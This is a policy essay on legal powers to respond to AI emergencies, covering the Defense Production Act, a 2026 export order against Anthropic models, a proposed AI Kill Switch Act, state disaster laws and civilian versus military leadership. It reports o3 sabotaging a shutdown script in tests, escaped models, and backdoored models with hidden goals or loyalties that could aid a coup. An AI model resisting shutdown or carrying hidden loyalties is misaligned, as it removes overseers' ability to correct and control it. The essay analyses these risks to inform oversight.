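*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) lists the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War, among the most promising US powers over AI. Officials mostly use it to make companies fill government orders before anyone else's. In an AI crisis, this could get investigators computing power within hours. The president can also make companies accept contracts and can allocate their services and facilities, but these broader powers are largely untested, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

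Recent presidents have greatly stretched the scope of the Defense Production Act. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists baby formula, bottled water for Puerto Rico, and gas and electricity for California utilities among the act's uses. Grabow (2026), a critic at the Cato Institute, complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used it to subsidize favored industries.

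But these orders all aimed to get more of something, and an AI emergency might require less. The allocation power could achieve that indirectly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a president might reserve so much computing power for a government project that private companies could not train leading models. Similarly, an order could assign a data center's chips to a government task, displacing the program running on them. A judge might well conclude that the order's real purpose was to stop that program.

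The act can also influence companies without a formal order. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make the company drop its limits. Rozenshtein thought the government had a reasonable argument if it only wanted different contract terms, and a much weaker one if it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, because a retrained model would look like a new product. Even so, the threat could change the company's behavior whether or not the government would win in court. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* describes a case from November. That law gives the president no say over a private company's staff, but an administration official said it could force Nvidia to shift production.

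Most of the Defense Production Act, the broadest economic emergency power in American law, also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, until a law passed that November extended it to January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). A later extension ran to September. That month President Trump said that the act and other existing laws were enough to control AI threats, but Phillips (2026) pointed out in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that the act would expire again in December.

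A few of the act's provisions are permanent, and planners could use them now. One shields companies from liability for obeying an order under the act, which would reassure a small cloud provider worried about being sued by a customer. Another lets competing companies prepare joint emergency work with the government without breaking antitrust law. Officials could probably use it to agree on shutdown procedures with the large cloud companies.

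The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the usual basis for sanctions. The government could use it to cut off a foreign customer's account at an American data center, but it is poorly suited to dealing with an American company's runaway model. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorize Trump's emergency tariffs, so judges may be wary of other new uses. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that neither this act nor the Defense Production Act is a sound basis for compulsory testing of models. They point to a power that doesn't involve compelling AI companies. If officials find that a significant cyber incident is imminent, CISA can draw on an emergency fund to help hospitals, companies and local governments protect their systems.

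Britain's Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers wider powers than any of these American laws, but for a shorter time. Ministers can make regulations that restrict movement or take property without compensation. These regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. They cannot ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. An emergency must threaten serious damage for the Act to apply, and it is unclear whether a model that had escaped but harmed nobody would meet that test.

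### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

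The legal basis for the restriction was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in a handful of countries, such as Russia and China, to restrict nearly all foreigners. Export rules apply when someone releases technology, but a customer who types a question never sees the model's code or weights. The government's best reply is that rivals can train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation.

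A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the export control order a week later, ending an 18-day standoff (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The withdrawal probably left the main questions undecided. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Ten days before the letter, an executive order had ruled out compulsory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April amount to licensing anyway.

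Improvised authority worked very quickly in this case, although people who want powers written in advance often say it is slow. The order's faults were that it cut off American customers whom the government had not said it wanted to cut off, and that it relied on Anthropic's willingness to obey. A company that resisted could have gone to court within days.

In April 1952, President Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, although no law allowed it. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and the strike that followed lasted 53 days. An AI law passed before an emergency could specify which customers keep access, who pays for the disruption and when an emergency order ends. It would also give companies a legal reason to obey the order first and dispute it later.

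### A required off switch

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

The secretary of homeland security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users as far as possible, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court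 within 60 days.

These procedures are reasonable, but the bill would miss some of the most likely emergencies. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that the July attack on Hugging Face was exempt. It defines companies by the models they offer to others, so it is unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, by which time copies of a model could be in many countries. Orders issued under the bill would also have no end date.

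Technical experts also doubt that an off switch would work when it mattered most, because a developer cannot stop copies of a model running on other people's computers. California lawmakers faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might switch off. The final text covered only copies under the developer's control, which addressed Li's objection but exempted the copies that are hardest to stop. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

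A model might also interfere with its own shutdown. Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 tests when it was told to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. The model could edit the script in these tests, which is a good reason to put the switch somewhere the model can't reach, such as the data center's network or power supply. A switch would also be a valuable target for hackers, who could use it to cut off every hospital and bank that relied on the model.

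The requirement could still be useful, because the companies in the 2026 incidents were mostly running the agents themselves, and a tested switch would probably stop a model run that way. The bill also asks officials to consider whether companies should be able to move users to a backup or an older version of a model. That ability might help more than the switch because, like reserves of food and power, it would make officials more willing to order a shutdown.

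### Flood laws and public alarm

In October 2026 the Cato Institute urged caution about governors' emergency powers over AI. Many states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made threat to life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property. Cato worries that public alarm or a company's own warning could be enough to prompt a declaration. It cites a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

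No governor appears to have declared an AI emergency, so the danger is still hypothetical, but COVID-19 showed how governors use emergency laws. In October 2020, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law because it let Governor Gretchen Whitmer extend an emergency indefinitely. Within days, the state health department reissued many of the same restrictions under a different law. Limiting one statute does little if officials can use another, and an AI emergency could involve disaster, cybersecurity and public utility laws at once.

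Until 2021, Pennsylvania's governor could renew 90-day emergency declarations, and the legislature needed a two-thirds vote to end one over the governor's veto. That year voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The cap has not prevented quick responses. When a section of Interstate 95 collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023, the governor declared an emergency and crews reopened the road in 12 days. But a long-running declaration on opioid deaths lapsed in August 2021 when lawmakers would not renew it. A cap suits sudden emergencies better than slow ones, so it would probably work well for an escaped AI model and badly for mass layoffs.

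Cato mainly criticizes these reforms for coming after governors had already used the powers, which made the reforms more partisan. For AI, it wants legislatures to require verifiable findings before a declaration, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also list the tools available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as taking property or suspending unrelated laws.

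Governors could still act in the first hours, so these limits would do little to hinder the response to a real crisis. The ban on taking property would need careful drafting so that it didn't block an order to disconnect particular machines in a data center, which a crisis might require.

### Could an emergency help someone seize power?

The deeper worry is that officials could use a real or exaggerated crisis to take power and keep it. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and troops went to parliament. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law less than three hours after the declaration. They succeeded partly because many soldiers moved slowly, and a commander later testified to not carrying out an order to drag lawmakers out.

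AI could weaken this protection, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a British research group. It describes three ways this might happen:

- Leaders replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only them, so nobody is left to refuse an order.
- Someone at an AI company builds hidden loyalties into a model, which passes them on when it helps to design its successors.
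- A few people get exclusive access to systems that are far better than any human at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

These scenarios all require AI much more capable than any that existed in 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it heavily. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, but such a model could help a coup only if the army using it failed to detect it in testing. A coup in a leading AI country is unlikely, but it would be bad enough to justify precautions that take little money or effort.

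An off-switch law could raise or lower the risk of a coup. An official who shut down every private model while the government kept its own would have the exclusive access that Forethought fears, and the Kill Switch Act would not cover government systems. But the same power might be the fastest way to stop a company's leaders from misusing a secretly loyal model. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that AI systems refuse to help with one. It also wants companies to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, which is harder to reconcile with protecting dangerous models from theft.

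### Civilian, intelligence or military leadership

Congress faced a similar choice over atomic energy after the Second World War. The Army had run the project that built the atomic bomb, and an early bill would have let military officers hold senior posts in the new atomic agency. Scientists campaigned against the bill, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a civilian commission. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a future government project to build AGI should also be under civilian control, because AGI's uses and dangers go far beyond war. Under this proposal, a civilian-led board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, would decide whether training could continue, and the president could order an immediate halt.

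That proposal concerns a government-run project, but the argument is stronger for private companies. An emergency leader would work mostly with cloud providers, hospitals, governors and courts, which deal with civilian officials every day. However, civilian agencies are often short of technical staff with security clearances and have less practice at working through the night.

Intelligence agencies would probably be the first to know if a foreign government had stolen an AI model. They can also pass on urgent news quickly. In its first year, an American warning system called CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the National Security Agency could run a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities.

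Secret agencies are poorly suited to leading the response because they are badly placed to instruct the public and have their own reasons to keep hacking tools. The National Security Agency knew about the Windows flaw behind WannaCry but told Microsoft only after learning that someone had taken its tool for exploiting it. It is therefore somewhat worrying that an intelligence chief heads the Super Intelligence Force.

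The argument for military leadership is mostly practical. The armed forces have full-time planners, secure communications and cyber units that can operate on foreign networks, which the FBI often cannot. If another state were attacking, the military would take a leading role anyway. But it has little authority over American companies unless a president uses an exception such as the Insurrection Act, and the Pentagon depends on the models it might have to shut down. Beijing could also see sending in the military as preparation for war, when the two governments might need to cooperate.

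A civilian should therefore lead by default, with intelligence and military officers assigned to help. The plan also has to specify who decides whether an incident has become an attack by another state, because command could then change hands during the crisis.

### Safeguards that both sides accept

Supporters and critics of emergency powers disagree about how likely an AI emergency is, but they want much the same things in the law. Cato, Rozenshtein and the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act all think legislators should set the rules, instead of leaving officials to rely on broad readings of old statutes. They also want someone other than the person giving the order to check the facts. Cato prefers an independent technical body. The bill requires the secretary to consult two other officials before giving an order and to check afterward that the company has complied.

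Powers that are easy to start and hard to extend also have wide support. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, but would require a written justification within an hour and more senior approval the longer the halt lasted. Cato's 14-day limit and Britain's seven-day rule apply the same principle to governments. Some members of Congress want to add it to the Defense Production Act. A proposal submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days after a report to Congress.

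The Kill Switch Act provides for court review and a report to Congress but sets no expiry date for emergency orders. Its sponsors could add one without making the power much less effective, since an order that lapsed after 14 days without a vote in Congress would still shut down a model in the first hour.
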